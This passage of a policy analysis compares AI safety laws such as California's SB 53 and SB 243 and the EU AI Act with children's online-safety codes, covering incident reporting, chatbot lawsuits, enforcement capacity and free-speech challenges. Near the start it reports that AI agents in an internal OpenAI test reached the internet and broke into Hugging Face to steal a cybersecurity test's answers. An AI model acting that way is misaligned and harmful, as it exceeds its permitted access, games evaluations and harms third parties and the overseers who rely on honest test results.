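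A much more serious event in July fell outside the law's reporting rule. OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in an internal test had got onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents joined the attack to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A state official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The law's categories of reportable incident mostly require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

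State officials turned to older laws instead. In their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), state attorneys general said that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, and told it to preserve its records. California opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed the company in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). No case under SB 53 appears to have followed. Ireland, which had no statutory children's code, likewise used general data protection law against Instagram and TikTok.

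OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California in August to make SB 53 go beyond reporting, according to Fortune (2026).

### Chatbots that children use

Children's chatbots fall under both kinds of rule, but neither covers them well. The UK Children's Code governs what a chatbot does with children's data, but the ICO has not updated it for AI. Posos Devrani cites the lawyer Lorna Woods's analysis that some standalone chatbots may fall outside the Online Safety Act, because they are neither search engines nor services where users interact with one another. The EU's AI Act does not treat a system as high-risk just because children are likely to use it.

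The ICO has acted once on a well-known children's chatbot, Snapchat's My AI. In October 2023 it provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the chatbot's risks to users aged 13 to 17. Snap wrote a fuller assessment, and the ICO closed the case in May 2024 without a penalty. The case shows that the existing rules can apply to a chatbot's use of data, but it didn't deal with what a chatbot says to a child in distress.

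Parents brought that problem to American courts. In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy who had killed himself sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI over his suicide, which followed long conversations with ChatGPT. That month California's Attorney General wrote to 12 AI companies about sexual conversations between chatbots and children, according to CyberScoop. In September he and his Delaware counterpart told OpenAI's board that the recent deaths were "unacceptable" (MLex, 2025, *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs*). The two had unusual leverage because they were also reviewing OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company.

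| Date | Legal event | Change by the company |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | First lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's death | Character.AI announces extra protections for under-18s |
| August–September 2025 | Parents sue OpenAI; two attorneys general warn it | OpenAI launches parental controls for ChatGPT |
| October 2025 | California's governor signs SB 243 on the 13th | Character.AI says on the 29th that it will end open-ended chat for under-18s |
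| January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect | OpenAI begins predicting which users are under 18 and giving them stricter settings |

SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI (O'Melveny, *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI*, 2025). Operators must also report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, remind users they know to be minors to take breaks, and have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. People harmed by a violation can sue, according to DLA Piper (2025).

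On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms. He thought it might amount to a ban. Technology companies said the bill would take away useful tools such as AI tutors, while James Steyer of Common Sense Media called the veto "deeply disappointing", Newsday reports. In early September 2026, another bill on children's chatbots, SB 1119, was awaiting Newsom's decision, according to the Daily Journal's *Newsom faces final decisions on AI, social media bills* (2026).

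The lawsuits came before the companies' changes, but SB 243 came after the first changes at both companies. The law may still have had some influence, since OpenAI launched its parental controls after the legislature had passed the bill. According to Posos Devrani's summary, Wood's second study found the cause of AI companies' recent changes unclear, though American lawsuits and state laws might have contributed. In 2021, by contrast, the ICO had published its standards well before the platforms changed their settings.

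The type of change also matters. OpenAI's first major step was a tool that parents have to set up, and few families use such tools on social media. Character.AI's ban went further than SB 243 requires and needs no action from parents, though it works only if the company knows a user's age. Florida's attorney general was not satisfied with OpenAI's controls. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against the company, filed in June, opens with the words "Not so" and a footnote to OpenAI's page about the controls.

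### Specific duties and visible compliance

Platforms responded most readily to the children's codes where the codes required a specific change. This suggests that SB 53's specific duties, such as publishing a framework or reporting an incident within 15 days, will be its most effective. Its general duty to manage catastrophic risk will probably have less effect, because each company decides what that means.

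Some of the vagueness is justified. The ICO knew what a location setting should look like, but there is no agreed test yet for whether a model can safely run on its own for a week, so a detailed rule could force companies to use a poor one. New York's requirements may have the best chance of becoming more specific, since its regulator can write rules without returning to the legislature.

Outsiders can check a platform's default settings for children by opening a test account. Researchers did this and found that many of the platforms' safety claims were false. Outsiders can check compliance with parts of the AI rules in similar ways. A tester can register as a 13-year-old and see whether a chatbot discloses that it is an AI, or ask a public model for help with a weapon. The Midas Project checked OpenAI by comparing two published documents.

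Outsiders cannot use test accounts to check a laboratory's internal safeguards, such as those that stop staff from stealing a model's weights, or to find out what an unreleased model did during a test. The public learned the details of the Hugging Face attack from OpenAI and the investigators it let in, METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI limited the investigators to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. The closest equivalent among the children's protections is the recommendation feed, where the ICO needed company records and made the least progress.

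The laws provide some ways around this. The EU can demand access to a model and has set up a confidential channel for whistleblowers. California's emergency office must publish annual incident reports from January 2027, according to ZwillGen, but they will be anonymised and combined. Readers won't be able to tell which company had a problem, so the reports will put less pressure on companies than the ICO's table of named platforms did.

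### Cost and competition

Social platforms hid teenagers' profiles from strangers but kept the personalised feeds that their business depends on. AI companies are likely to make similar choices, because publishing a framework takes little effort, while delaying a model can lose a company its lead. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a pattern of companies not keeping safety promises that conflict with a release. The Midas Project is a campaign group, and the companies dispute some of its cases, but the pattern is consistent with what platforms did.

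SB 53 lets companies abandon an expensive promise by changing their framework, if they publish the change and their reasons for it. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause development therefore did not necessarily break the law. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project describes companies' duty as choosing a plan, changing it when necessary, and "not violating or lying about it".

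A rule that binds every company should ease competitive pressure, because none loses users to rivals by following it. The UK code gave every platform the same standard for private accounts. SB 53 sets a common standard only in part, since every large developer must publish a framework but is bound only by its own. A company that promises more therefore takes on more legal risk. The EU comes closer to a common minimum because its duties apply to companies whether or not they signed its code of practice.

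The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave its lowest safety score to Mistral, Europe's leading AI company. This is weak evidence against the EU's rules, because they apply equally to American companies selling in Europe and because the index was published in July, before the Commission could fine anyone.

### One policy for the whole world

Platforms applied many of their 2021 defaults worldwide but gave 17-year-olds different settings in different countries, which is easy to do because platforms already know roughly where each account is. AI developers have more reason to adopt a single policy, because training a separate model for each country would be very expensive. They can still vary the filters, notices and age limits around the model.

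Companies can reuse documents across jurisdictions even more easily. OpenAI wrote one framework for both California's SB 53 and the EU's code, according to CIO Dive. One of its four risk categories, harmful manipulation, comes from the EU's rules and isn't among the catastrophic risks in SB 53. American readers will therefore see a promise that American law did not require, much as American teenagers got some of the British defaults.

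AI companies could also avoid binding rules by delaying or withholding a model in Europe, much as Imgur blocked British users instead of adding age checks. The largest developers have more to lose than Imgur did, but a smaller one might decide that European customers aren't worth the work of complying.

### Regulators' staff and powers

The AI Office has 145 staff, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, a Commission official told Soares. The ICO had the equivalent of about 22 people on its children's programme. The AI Office also has the advantage that it can concentrate on a handful of companies, while the UK code covers thousands of services. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI estimates that only about 35 of the AI Office's staff work on enforcement and wants them to focus on the most capable models. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts in the 2027 budget.

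The AI Office can fine a company, and it can also order the company to reduce a risk or take a model off the market. Those orders could matter more than the fines, because a fine comes after the harm. TikTok's British penalty became final more than six years after the conduct it punished. OpenAI went from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6 Astra in seven months, so by the end of a case that long, few people would still be using the model involved.

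California has fewer tools. The Attorney General can sue over a breach and has been building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026), but SB 53 does not let him write rules or order audits. Under the final bill, the state's technology department can only recommend to the legislature that it make changes, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The ICO has stronger powers but achieved little on recommendation feeds, so California will probably struggle to change the practices that AI companies most want to keep.

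### The free speech risk to AI disclosure laws

SB 53 requires companies to write about risk. So did the impact assessments in California's design code, which the Ninth Circuit blocked as probably compelled speech. As of early December 2026, no court appeared to have ruled on whether SB 53 has the same flaw. A law that only requires disclosure can still be challenged. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the closest precedent besides the design code, the Ninth Circuit found that California probably could not make social networks report how they define and handle hate speech and similar content.

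There is a strong argument that SB 53 differs from the two earlier laws, which made companies state opinions on lawful but controversial content. SB 53 concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and it mostly requires a company to describe its own practices and report events. American courts are more lenient when a law makes a business state uncontroversial facts about its own product. SB 53 also doesn't require companies to reach particular conclusions or push them to remove lawful material.

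The argument is weaker for risk assessments. Deciding whether a model's risk of catastrophe is acceptable takes judgement, and a developer who thinks such fears are exaggerated could argue that the law forces it into a political debate. A court might then block the assessment requirement but uphold the one for incident reports. A notice that the user is talking to an AI is plainly factual, but a law limiting what a chatbot may say to a 15-year-old would look much more like a rule on content.

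The companies best placed to sue have shown little interest in doing so. OpenAI says it complies and has asked for a stronger law, whereas the large platforms fought California's design code through NetChoice. The federal government is a more likely opponent. A December 2025 executive order directs agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the administration would need to win in court or persuade Congress to act.

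The First Amendment does not bind the EU, but the Commission faces political pressure from the United States. When it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a separate competition law, Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened Europe with serious consequences.
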